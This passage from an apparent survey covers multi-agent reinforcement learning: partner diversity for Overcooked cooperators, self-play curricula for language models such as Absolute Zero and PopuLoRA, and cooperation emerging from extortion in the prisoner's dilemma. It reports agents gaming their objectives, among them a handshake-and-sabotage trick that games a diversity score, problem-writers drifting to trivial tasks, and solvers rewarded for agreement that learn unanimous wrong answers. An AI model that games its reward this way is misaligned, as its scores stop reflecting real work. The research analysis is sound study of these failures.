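$$J(\bar{\pi})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\bar{\pi}}\Big[R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, and $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. In practice, each agent receives an extra $-\alpha\log\bar{\pi}(a\mid s)$ for the action it takes. An action that the population takes 10% of the time in some situation earns a bonus of $2.3\alpha$, and one that it takes 90% of the time earns only $0.1\alpha$. Zhao and colleagues could have rewarded the differences between every pair of agents directly, but that takes more computation as the population grows, and the measure of difference has no upper limit, which can destabilise training. They proved that the entropy of the average policy is a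 lower bound on a broader measure, which adds the average randomness of the individual agents to the average difference between pairs. Raising the entropy therefore guarantees a minimum for that sum, but not for the differences alone.

The weakness of this bonus appears when the entropy is split into two parts, as *PopGen* does:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar{\pi})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathcal{H}(\pi^{(i)})+\mathrm{JSD}(\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(n)}).$$

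The first part is the randomness within each agent, and the second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the disagreement between agents. Suppose two agents reach a fork in a corridor. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is an even split. If both toss a coin, the average policy is the same and earns the same bonus. A cooperator can learn two conventions from the first pair, but it learns only that its partners are unpredictable from the second.

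Some of the entropy that Zhao and colleagues measured must have come from randomness within individual agents. In one kitchen, the two largest values of $\alpha$ gave a population entropy of 1.791. The maximum for six actions is $\ln 6\approx 1.792$, so the average policy was almost completely random. Five agents that each always chose a different action would have a population entropy of only $\ln 5\approx 1.61$.

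Much like AlphaStar's matchmaking, their method also ranks partners by how well the cooperator scores with them and picks the lowest-scoring ones most often for practice. With four partners and the simplest setting, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the highest-scoring partner to the lowest. Zhao and colleagues found that the cooperator needed both the entropy bonus and this ranking for its best results. Paired with a model of human play, it beat Fictitious Co-Play in all five kitchens, with a training population of five agents instead of ten. It also had the highest average score with people recruited online, and did about as well as two people playing together. However, the scores for two of the weaker methods in that comparison came from an earlier study with different participants.

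Trajectory diversity rewards only disagreement between partners, measured over whole games instead of single actions. It raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the sequences of states and actions that different partners produce. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that such statistical differences can be trivial. Two cooks who do the same job but take different routes across the kitchen count as different. In *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022), researchers trained the same system once with trajectory diversity and once with diversity of single actions. They got similar results and concluded that the choice of diversity term had little effect.

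Random reward shaping makes the partners weigh aims differently, which none of the other methods is designed to do. Each partner receives a hidden extra reward for randomly chosen events, such as picking up plates, so it develops a bias like one a person might have. In a version that Loo and colleagues describe, the developers then train a second agent as the best response to each biased partner and add both to the pool. The cooperator learns to work around its partners' aims without learning to share them.

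### Partners that differ by sabotage

Another way to avoid trivial differences is to define two partners as different only if they play badly together. Each new partner then maximises

$$J(\pi,\pi)-\lambda\max_{k}J(\pi,\pi_k),$$

its score with its own copy minus a multiple of its best score with any existing partner $\pi_k$. In the landmark game, if the pool already contains agents that go west and south, a new agent can do well by this measure if it goes north.

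The new agent can also do well by cheating. Suppose it starts every game by stepping back and forth twice. If its partner does the same, it is playing with its own copy, and both go west. If not, it wanders off and the game fails. It scores perfectly with its copy and zero with everyone else, without learning a new convention. Loo and colleagues call the opening signal a handshake and the rest self-sabotage. A cooperator that trains with such a partner learns nothing useful, because the partner refuses to work with it whatever it does.

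The CoMeDi method, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, counters this with mixed play. A game begins with an existing partner making some of the moves. At a random moment the new agent takes over both roles, and only the reward from then on counts. An agent that had begun to sabotage the game would then have to earn its reward from the position it had damaged, so it learns to keep playing competently in situations that a stranger has helped to create. If it still scores badly with existing partners, this is probably because its conventions really do differ from theirs.

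Mixed play requires many extra games. Loo and colleagues instead train a world model, a learned simulator of the game, and have each new agent practise in it with a copy of itself, starting from positions that first arose in play with other partners. This also prevented sabotage, and the amount of play in the real game grew only in proportion to the number of partners. The resulting pool was about as diverse as those produced by earlier methods.

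### Four games, two benefits

Training with varied partners may help more in Overcooked than in other games. An experiment tested this in Overcooked and three other games. In HarvestPatch, six players gather apples that regrow only if some are left nearby, so their interests partly conflict. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. The third was a simple grid version of Capture the Flag, with two players on each team.

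The researchers trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents on a single level of each game, plus populations of 16 for Capture the Flag. The members of each population learned together, unlike in Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers measured behavioural diversity by estimating the chance that two randomly chosen members would act differently in the same situation. Diversity rose with population size in all four games, although the training did not reward it. They then formed groups from separate populations and compared the scores.

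In Overcooked and Capture the Flag, agents from larger populations did better. Most of the gain came from adding a second agent. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size made no detectable difference, and self-play agents earned as much as agents from a population of eight. The reason is not clear from the experiment. Perhaps avoiding other players in Traffic Navigation takes much the same behaviour whoever they are, whereas two cooks in Overcooked have to divide up a chain of jobs. Whatever the reason, more behavioural diversity in training did not reliably make agents better with strangers.

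Varied levels helped more consistently. The researchers trained self-play agents on between one and 10,000 generated levels. As the number of levels grew, the performance gap between familiar and new levels shrank in all four games, and it almost closed at around 1,000 levels. In Overcooked, agents that had seen more levels also did better on new levels with partners from other training runs.

### Varied kitchens instead of varied partners

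Jha and colleagues dropped the pool of partners. They first tried a simple game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points by standing on different green squares. An ordinary self-play agent might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. A Fictitious Co-Play agent learns to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails if the squares move. Jha and colleagues therefore trained an agent by plain self-play, with the agents and squares starting in new places every game. On the original layout, which this agent had never seen, it scored 0.931 with new partners, compared with 0.955 for perfect play.

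For Overcooked, they wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens, and trained agents on kitchens from it, leaving out the five standard ones. Two baselines, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, trained in the standard kitchens. Every method got the same 3 billion steps of play. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes E3T as making partners by mixing the agent's own policy with a random one, while the agent learns to predict what its partner will do. In cross-play on the standard kitchens, the agents from varied kitchens scored higher than both baselines. On 100 new kitchens, both baselines scored zero.

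Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. Even so, people rated these agents the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and the agents bumped into their partners least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that follows its partner's lead will deliver less soup when the partner plays poorly. They also found that extra training in one kitchen made an agent better with new partners there but worse in new kitchens.

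Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that varied partners are often not enough. They create virtual versions of a game by blocking off some of its states, without changing the game itself. This exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner, and they report that the agent then worked well with people.

### Both kinds of variety at once

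Varied surroundings do not always prevent private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained on varied layouts coped well with new goal positions but scored lower with an unfamiliar partner. It is unclear why varied layouts were enough in Jha and colleagues' green-squares game but not in this one, since both are essentially a choice between two places.

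Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train six partners by self-play and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then train a cooperator with these frozen partners, using generated layouts in both stages. The cooperator also learns to predict the next state of the game. To do this well, it must anticipate its partner's move. In the foraging game with new partners and new goal positions, this agent scored about twice as much as one trained only on varied layouts.

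In Overcooked, the baselines included Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' method. The new agents had the highest average cross-play score on the standard kitchens, which they had not seen in training, and did best on 100 generated kitchens. Seventy-three people played one game with each kind of agent, in one of two standard kitchens. The players scored highest with the new agents and rated them the most adaptable.

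The agents appear to adjust to their partner's skill during a game. The researchers could predict from an agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and the prediction improved as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently counting on the partner to finish filling it. With a weaker partner, it more often chose a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

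Varied partners don't fully explain this improvement. Without the prediction task, the agents' cross-play scores fell clearly, and according to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group had already tried combining the two kinds of variety with standard models and got poor results. The winning agent also didn't have the most diverse partners. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement within each pool by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and their own pool scored 0.30, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi, 0.34 for maximum-entropy training and 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play. These scores are averages, so a diverse pool can still contain near-duplicates. In one kitchen, two of the partners from maximum-entropy training had a divergence of only 0.005.

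### Partners written by a language model

*PopGen* tries to avoid trivial differences between partners by first describing each partner in words. A language model proposes many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in getting onions into the pot, and selects those that are realistic, relevant and specific. It then writes a short program for each style, instead of playing the part itself as language models do when they simulate users. A second model checks recordings of each program's play against the description, and the first model revises any program that does not match. The programs then serve as frozen partners for a cooperator.

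The researchers compared this with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and CoMeDi in four games, including Overcooked and the landmark game. They tested the cooperators with 16 hand-written programs, four for each game, which the language models never saw. *PopGen*'s cooperator had the highest average score with 14 of them, and CoMeDi's had the highest with the other two.

A further experiment in Overcooked varied the number of distinct partners while keeping the pool at eight, so a pool with two distinct partners held four copies of each. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised average reward with the test partners by 34%, after which reward levelled off. The effect on the worst case may matter more. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult test partner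 rose well above zero, to as much as 39 points. The researchers explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a partner that resembles any given stranger.

The comparison probably overstates *PopGen*'s advantage in Overcooked, though. Two of the baselines trained their cooperators with self-play agents that delivered almost no soup even when paired with copies of themselves, so those cooperators had poor partners to learn from. *PopGen*'s version of Fictitious Co-Play also used four separately trained agents, while Strouse and colleagues had used 32. The Overcooked test partners are specialists, such as one that only loads the pot and another that only fetches dishes and serves, and a language model is likely to propose partners like these. The *PopGen* researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested their agents with people, who switch jobs, hesitate and make mistakes.

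## How agents set each other's tasks

Jha and colleagues' generator produced kitchens without regard to what the cooks could already do. A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks adjusted to the learner's ability as it improves, and developers usually have to design it. Agents can also create one for each other, sometimes just by competing. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Nobody had planned these stages. Other methods explicitly assign one agent to choose another's tasks.

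### Hard but possible

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, for instance by walking through a maze and switching off a light. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment can be reset, repeat it. Leaving out a scaling factor, their rewards are

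$$R_B=-t_B,\qquad R_A=\max(0,\;t_B-t_A),$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps that each takes. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the time left in the episode. Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps. If Bob fails a task that took Alice 5 steps, Alice earns $25-5=20$. If the task took Alice 10 steps, Alice earns only $20-10=10$. A task that Bob finishes as fast as Alice earns Alice nothing. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, which tends to lie just beyond Bob's ability.

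Alice can only set tasks within an existing environment. POET, a method from 2019, also creates the environments, which are terrains for a simulated walker. It tests every agent on each new terrain and discards terrains based on a score threshold that the developers set by hand. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues object that this wastes a lot of computation.

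Their own method, PAIRED, addresses a problem that any task-setter can have. If an agent designs mazes and earns reward when the learner fails, it can simply wall off the goal. PAIRED adds a second learner, the antagonist, and rewards the designer for the gap between the two learners:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P,\pi^A)=U^{\theta}(\pi^A)-U^{\theta}(\pi^P).$$

Here $\theta$ is the maze, $U^\theta$ is the total reward an agent gets in it, $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy, and $\pi^P$ is the policy of the protagonist, the agent the developers want to train. In an unsolvable maze, both learners score 0, so the designer gets 0. In an easy maze, both might score 0.9, and the designer again gets 0. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the designer gets 0.7. As the protagonist masters the simple mazes, the designer has to find harder ones to keep getting reward. PAIRED's protagonists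 did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random layouts or against a designer trained only to make them fail.

Strictly, regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, which the antagonist only approximates. The designer therefore gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither learner can solve yet, just as for an impossible one. Later methods for language models have the same limitation.

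### One model in both roles

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applied the idea to a language model that writes and solves its own coding problems, with no human-written problems. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. A Python executor runs each proposed program to get the right answer, and rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts each problem several times. If it succeeds in a fraction $\bar r$ of attempts, the proposing role gets a reward of $1-\bar r$, or 0 if the model always or never solves the problem.

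After this training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on code and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the training had not covered. Training the proposer contributed little. In a test on a related model, the average was 46.8 when both roles were trained and 45.4 when only the solver was. Showing the proposer its earlier problems and asking for a different one mattered more, since the average fell to 43.8 without this.

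### Teachers and students on one frozen model

*PopuLoRA*, published in May 2026, gives the two roles to separate adapters, four teachers and four students, on a frozen 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A training step runs as follows:

1. The program pairs each teacher with a student, favouring pairs of similar strength.
2. Each teacher writes 72 problems, 24 of each of *Absolute Zero*'s three kinds, and the executor discards the invalid ones.
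3. The student attempts each remaining problem eight times, and the executor marks the answers.
4. The program updates all eight adapters, each on its own rewards.

The student's reward for one attempt is

$$R_{\text{student}}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the answer is correct}\\-0.5&\text{if it is wrong but in the right format}\\-1&\text{if the format is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The teacher's reward for one problem depends on $\rho$, the fraction of the student's attempts that succeed:

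$$R_{\text{teacher}}=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the problem is invalid}\\0&\text{if }\rho=0\\1-\rho&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the student solves a problem in none of eight attempts, the teacher earns 0. With two correct attempts it earns $1-\tfrac28=0.75$, and with eight it earns 0 again. The highest reward, 0.875, comes when the student succeeds exactly once. However, if the teacher aims for problems that hard, the student will often fail all eight attempts and the teacher will earn nothing. If the student succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently, the teacher's expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$. This is greatest when $p$ is about 0.26, so the rule favours problems that the student solves about a quarter of the time.

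This reward has nearly the same form as the one in *Absolute Zero*, except that the model attempting the problem has different weights from the model that wrote it.

Every adapter has a skill rating, which rises when it does better in a pairing than the ratings predicted. Every ten steps, the program uses this rating, minus a deduction for uncertainty, to choose which adapter in each group to replace. The original population-based training changed only a copy's hyperparameters, whereas *PopuLoRA* changes the weights, in two ways.

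Mutation starts from one parent and has four operators. Two add random noise, one to the whole adapter and the other to a random third of its parts. The other two first split the adapter's change to the base model into separate directions, each with its own strength. One of them then slightly alters the strengths and rotates the directions, while the other deletes a random subset of the directions, which the child has to relearn.

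Crossover combines two parents. A child may take all of each layer's weights from one parent, or take some of the directions from one parent and the rest from the other. Another operator deletes most of each parent's weights at random, scales up the remainder to compensate, and averages the results. The last operator moves from the first parent towards the second and overshoots, so a weight that is 0.2 in the first parent and 0.4 in the second might be 0.5 in the child.

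Each operation takes seconds. In separate tests, children regained their parents' level of reward within 10 to 20 steps, and children of two parents trained on different kinds of problem could handle both kinds. But selection happens every ten steps, so a child in the live population may be considered for replacement before its reward has recovered.

### Why a single agent drifts towards easy problems

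The baseline is a single adapter that both writes and solves problems, as in *Absolute Zero*, with the same settings as each member of the population. It soon solved nearly every problem it wrote. Its programs became shorter and less nested, with fewer branches and variables, and its responses shrank to about 250 tokens. One program from step 100 only multiplied a number by three, though the researchers chose it as the most trivial example they could find. In the population, students' success rates fell when teachers found harder problems and rose as students caught up. The programs grew more complex on all four measures, and responses reached about 1,000 tokens.

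The penalty for invalid problems may explain why this drift happened even though a problem that the model always solves earns nothing. Once the model solves almost everything it writes, all its valid problems earn about 0, so the reward no longer favours harder ones. Invalid problems still earn less than 0, and a long, complicated program is more likely to crash than a short one, so the only remaining pressure is towards short programs that are unlikely to crash.

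*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) directly observed this loss of signal. Under one training algorithm, the solver's answers quickly lost their variety, so it solved most problems either every time or never, and the agent that wrote the problems had nothing to learn from. Under another algorithm, the solver's answers stayed varied, and the problem-writer learned to write problems of varying difficulty. Changing how the solver trained was enough to prevent the loss of signal without using a population of agents.

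Single-model training doesn't always drift towards easy problems. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) took 800 problems from different stages of an *Absolute Zero* run, had two fixed models attempt each one eight times, and found that the later problems were harder. The drift in *PopuLoRA*'s baseline may therefore be partly due to its settings, such as training a small adapter instead of the whole model. Chae and colleagues also found that the model's outputs became less varied during training, especially in the solving role. After training, the model did better than its base model when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but with many attempts the base model did at least as well. They concluded that self-play had mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already find.

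### Results against the single agent

According to *PopuLoRA*'s main text, the population's average score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, was 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single agent. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the population's average was 69.8% and the single agent's score was 59.4%, although neither had trained on mathematics. The population also led by smaller margins on the other tests compared in the text.

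A table in the paper's appendix gives different figures for the same comparison. The single agent scores 65.5% on MATH-500 in that table, which reduces the population's lead from about ten points to about four. The population also falls slightly behind on the AIME 2024 and GSM8K mathematics tests. It still leads on LiveCodeBench, by more than ten points. The figures below come from the appendix and use the students' scores for each population.

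| | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Minerva (mathematics) | HumanEval+ (coding) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base model | 14.3 | 55.0 | 15.8 | 79.3 | 38.8 |
| Single agent | 16.5 | 65.5 | 23.3 | 79.0 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 17.3 | 73.8 | 22.8 | 82.9 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.4 | 70.0 | 30.5 | 80.2 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (half the training) | 20.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 | 80.9 | 42.5 |

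*PopuLoRA*'s single agent may also be a weak baseline. *Absolute Zero*'s 7-billion-parameter coding model, also a single agent, scored 31.7% on LiveCodeBench. The two papers evidently tested differently, since the untrained base model scored 19.9% in *Absolute Zero* and 14.3% in *PopuLoRA*. Relative to those scores, *Absolute Zero*'s agent gained about 12 points and *PopuLoRA*'s population about 13. *Absolute Zero*'s agent had the advantage of training all its parameters, for 50% more steps. *PopuLoRA* also tested that agent directly, and the population's best student matched or beat it on most tests.

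To measure the variety of the problems, the researchers divided the space of possible programs into 4,096 cells using the four measures of complexity, and tracked how many cells contained a problem. The population kept filling new cells throughout training, while the single agent levelled off early. This comparison is weaker than it looks because four teachers write four times as many problems per step as one agent, so they would probably fill more cells even if each teacher's problems were no more varied. The researchers also estimated the single agent's coverage by dividing the number of problems in its archive by 4,096, instead of counting the filled cells.

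### What the population adds

One teacher and one student were enough to avoid the collapse, and the pair's average score was almost the same as the larger population's. The population was about ten points ahead on LiveCodeBench and eight on Minerva, but behind on MATH-500 and HumanEval+. *PopuLoRA* concludes that separating the two roles is the main cause of the improvement.

Training with a population could still help. A teacher that meets only one student may learn to exploit that student's weaknesses, much as two cooks trained together settle on a convention that other partners don't share. A changing set of students should push the teacher towards problems that are hard for students in general. The lead on LiveCodeBench fits this explanation, since contest problems look little like the short programs used in training.

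The experiment cannot separate this benefit from the effect of extra computation. Each of the eight adapters had as many updates as the single agent, so the population had eight times as many. Because the adapters share the base model's computation, this increased the running time only from 61 hours to 80. A fairer test would train one pair for four times as long, or train four pairs without mixing partners. Without such runs, the LiveCodeBench result could come from the mixing of partners, from the repeated selection of winners, or partly from chance. The small differences between adapters do not show how much results vary by chance, because the adapters trained together and descended from one another.

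In both the pair and the larger population, teachers averaged 44.9% on the ten tests, almost as much as the students, even though teachers earn reward only for writing problems. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something both jobs teach, perhaps the habit of reasoning about code at length, rather than from practice on ever harder problems.

It is also unclear how different the agents became from one another. Students varied in which teachers' problems they could solve, which suggests some specialisation, but all eight adapters scored between 26.9% and 27.5% on LiveCodeBench. *PopuLoRA* measures the variety of the problems in detail, but does not report whether the agents fail on the same test questions. A population that writes varied problems could still make mostly the same errors.

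All these results come from one base model and one domain, Python programs checked by an executor. No independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026.

### Other ways to keep problems varied

Most rival methods use only one or two agents. R-Zero (2025) trains a problem-writer and a solver as separate copies of one base model. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), it typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds, so separating the roles isn't always enough. R-Zero also has no executor and treats the solver's majority answer as correct, which may contribute to the decline. *R-Diverse* attributes the decline to problems that only seem varied. A batch may contain no repeats but resemble earlier batches, and problems with different wording may exercise the same skill. A version that compared problems across rounds and by the skills they require kept improving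 for five rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) similarly found that problem-writers stagnate early in training and that standard measures of diversity don't detect this.

Other researchers change the problem-writer's reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the usual reward for difficulty with one based on how a problem changes the solver. Chae and colleagues tried a reward that was highest for problems solved half the time, but final accuracy fell by 2%.

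The choice of training problems may matter more than the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to write programs and to predict their output. At first, it predicted the output correctly 14% of the time. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward for predictions depended only on how often they agreed with one another. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even when predictions were checked by running the programs. The model had begun writing programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

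This filter prevents meaningless problems but not easy ones. *PopuLoRA*'s single agent had the same kind of filter, and its problems still became trivial. Filtering by difficulty might help. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' *RAGEN* (2025), language-model agents trained on their own attempts at simple games and puzzles often began repeating a few fixed lines of reasoning. The researchers then kept only the starting situations where an agent's results varied most between attempts, which excludes tasks that it always or never completes. In one game, keeping the most variable half prevented this collapse entirely. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) instead guards against forgetting by drawing a fifth of the solver's training problems from an archive of earlier ones.

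Nearly all these remedies need a reliable way to check answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), a survey, notes that tasks such as interpreting a subtle metaphor have no equivalent of an executor. The problem-writer cannot gauge how difficult its tasks are, and it tends to favour neat, familiar ones. Agreement between solvers is an unreliable substitute. When Pu and colleagues removed the filter and rewarded agreement, the solver learned within about 200 steps to give nearly unanimous answers that were almost always wrong. Letting through just 5% of the faulty programs opened a large gap between agreement and accuracy during training, well before test scores fell.

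## How mixed populations learn to cooperate

The cooks in Overcooked share every reward, so neither can gain by failing to cooperate, but agents that act for different people or companies often can. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web crawlers collecting training data for language models. Each crawler gained by downloading as much as it could, and together they knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. In a social dilemma like this one, the whole group ends up worse off when each agent does what is best for itself.

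### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
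| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the partner gains 2. Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 point more by defecting. But if both defect, each gets 0, whereas each would get 1 if both cooperated.

In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to earlier moves. One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, opens by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move. Over 100 rounds with a tit-for-tat player, a partner that always cooperates earns 100 points and one that always defects earns 2. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching strategy alone, but so are two players who always defect.

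Independent learners, which each maximise their own reward and treat the other player as part of the environment, usually end up in the second equilibrium. Early in training, a partner's moves are close to random and hardly depend on what the learner did before, so the learner saves a point each time it defects and loses almost nothing later. Both players therefore learn to defect. Once they nearly always do, a player that tries cooperating loses a point and gets nothing back. Each defection also helps teach the partner not to cooperate, but an ordinary learning algorithm doesn't account for this effect.

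### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Learning-aware agents take into account how their behaviour affects their partners' learning. A 2018 algorithm called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) does this by estimating how an agent's behaviour will change its partner's next learning update. Two LOLA agents can learn to cooperate, but it was unclear why selfish agents would use this influence to do so.

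In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced cooperation in mixed populations to extortion. They first paired learning-aware agents with naive learners, which simply adjust their policies to earn more from whatever partner they meet. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive learners by returning cooperation just often enough to keep them cooperating.

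For example, suppose an extorter always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates three times out of four after its partner cooperates. Each cooperative move costs the partner 1 point and brings back 2 points three quarters of the time, for an average profit of half a point. A partner that adapts to earn more will therefore learn to cooperate every time. The average payoffs per round are:

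| Partner's behaviour | Partner earns | Extorter earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates half the time, at random | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Always cooperates | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The extorter ends up with more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation. This works only because its partner adapts, since the extorter couldn't get anything from a partner that always defected.

Suppose two such extorters meet and both open by cooperating. Each returns only three quarters of the other's cooperative moves, so cooperation soon dies out and each earns about 4 points in a 100-round game. If one starts returning every cooperative move, its total rises to 6, because its partner still returns most of them, and the partner's total rises to 9. The partner can gain by making the same change. Once both have done so, they are playing tit-for-tat and earn 100 points each. In this simplified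 game, the incentive to return more disappears if the partner returns less than half of the cooperative moves it receives.

Meulemans and colleagues observed the same change when they trained two learning-aware agents with extortionate policies against each other. They also trained mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents. The learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with one another, even if they had started by always defecting, but they kept extorting the naive learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against one another, apparently because they had no chance to see how their actions could change a partner's behaviour.

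### Cooperation from varied partners

Meulemans and colleagues had to design two kinds of learner to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues found that ordinary learners could fill both roles if their partners were varied enough.

Their learners are small neural networks that can use the whole history of a 100-round game. Each learner plays half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, and is not told which kind of partner it has. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard method. In the other, which they developed themselves, the agent learns to predict how a game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move. The learners came to cooperate with one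 another under both methods, over 10 random seeds.

Weis and colleagues then tested the proposed explanation one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to infer during a game what kind of partner it faced and to switch to the best response, without any change to its parameters.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking advantage of the way it adapted. The extorter averaged about 0.9 points a round with the researchers' own method and 1.25 with A2C.
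3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training then made both more cooperative from the start.

In the mixed population, all of this happens at once. The fixed strategies keep the learners adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and their attempts to extort each other turn into cooperation.

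Two further experiments removed parts of this process, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the learners still played varied partners but were told each partner's fixed strategy, or that the partner was another learner, so they had nothing to infer. In the other, the learners played only against one other learner. Cooperation therefore depended on having to work out who each partner was, as well as on meeting many partners. The learners did not need different values to cooperate, since they all tried only to maximise their own points.

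The result is less reliable with A2C. Some pairs of A2C extorters began to cooperate in the third step but later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The experiments also cover only one two-player game with two possible moves, so they establish a mechanism but don't show how often it would operate in other settings.

### Random encounters

Even learners that cannot adapt during a game may cooperate if they keep changing partners during training. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) trained populations of 50 selfish agents whose moves depended only on the previous round. Some agents kept the same partner throughout training, while others got a random new partner after every update.

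In the prisoner's dilemma, the fixed pairs learned to defect almost immediately. The randomly paired agents also drifted towards defection at first, but ended up mostly cooperating. Random pairing also did better in three other games. In one, a moderate level of giving was best for the group, and the agents settled on that level instead of giving as much as possible. In another, where repeated mutual defection damaged the environment for both players, fixed pairs learned to cooperate about two thirds of the time and randomly paired agents learned to cooperate fully.

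Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate even after a partner has defected. Other agents exploit these strategies in the short run, but an extorter that meets enough forgiving partners learns to cooperate more. A fixed pair stuck in mutual defection never meets such a partner. Cooperation often emerged in populations of only ten agents. However, the most extreme variety in starting strategies gave the worst results, because agents that are almost certain to cooperate or defect get little signal to change.

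Merrill and McAvoy also found that two extorters push each other towards defection, the opposite of what Weis and colleagues observed. Merrill and McAvoy used different payoffs and agents that could not adapt within a game, which may explain the disagreement. Earlier studies had found that random pairing led to defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that those studies may have trained for too few episodes, used an unsuitable learning algorithm or let each pair play only one round. Random encounters can help selfish learners cooperate, but the outcome depends heavily on how the experiment is set up.

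Mixing can also affect which agents get copied. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied language models in a game where players contribute to a common fund and risk a loss if the fund falls short. When the whole population played in one group and copied whoever earned most, selection favoured the smallest contributor, because everyone benefited equally from the fund and whoever contributed least kept the most. In larger, randomly mixed populations, selection favoured players who contributed exactly their fair share when the risk was moderate or high, probably because groups with more fair contributors succeeded more often.

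### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with an advantage over small networks because they learned human norms of cooperation in training. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning soon removed this advantage. They trained adapters for several open models in three two-player games, rewarding each agent for its own score, and the agents ended up playing greedily in every game.

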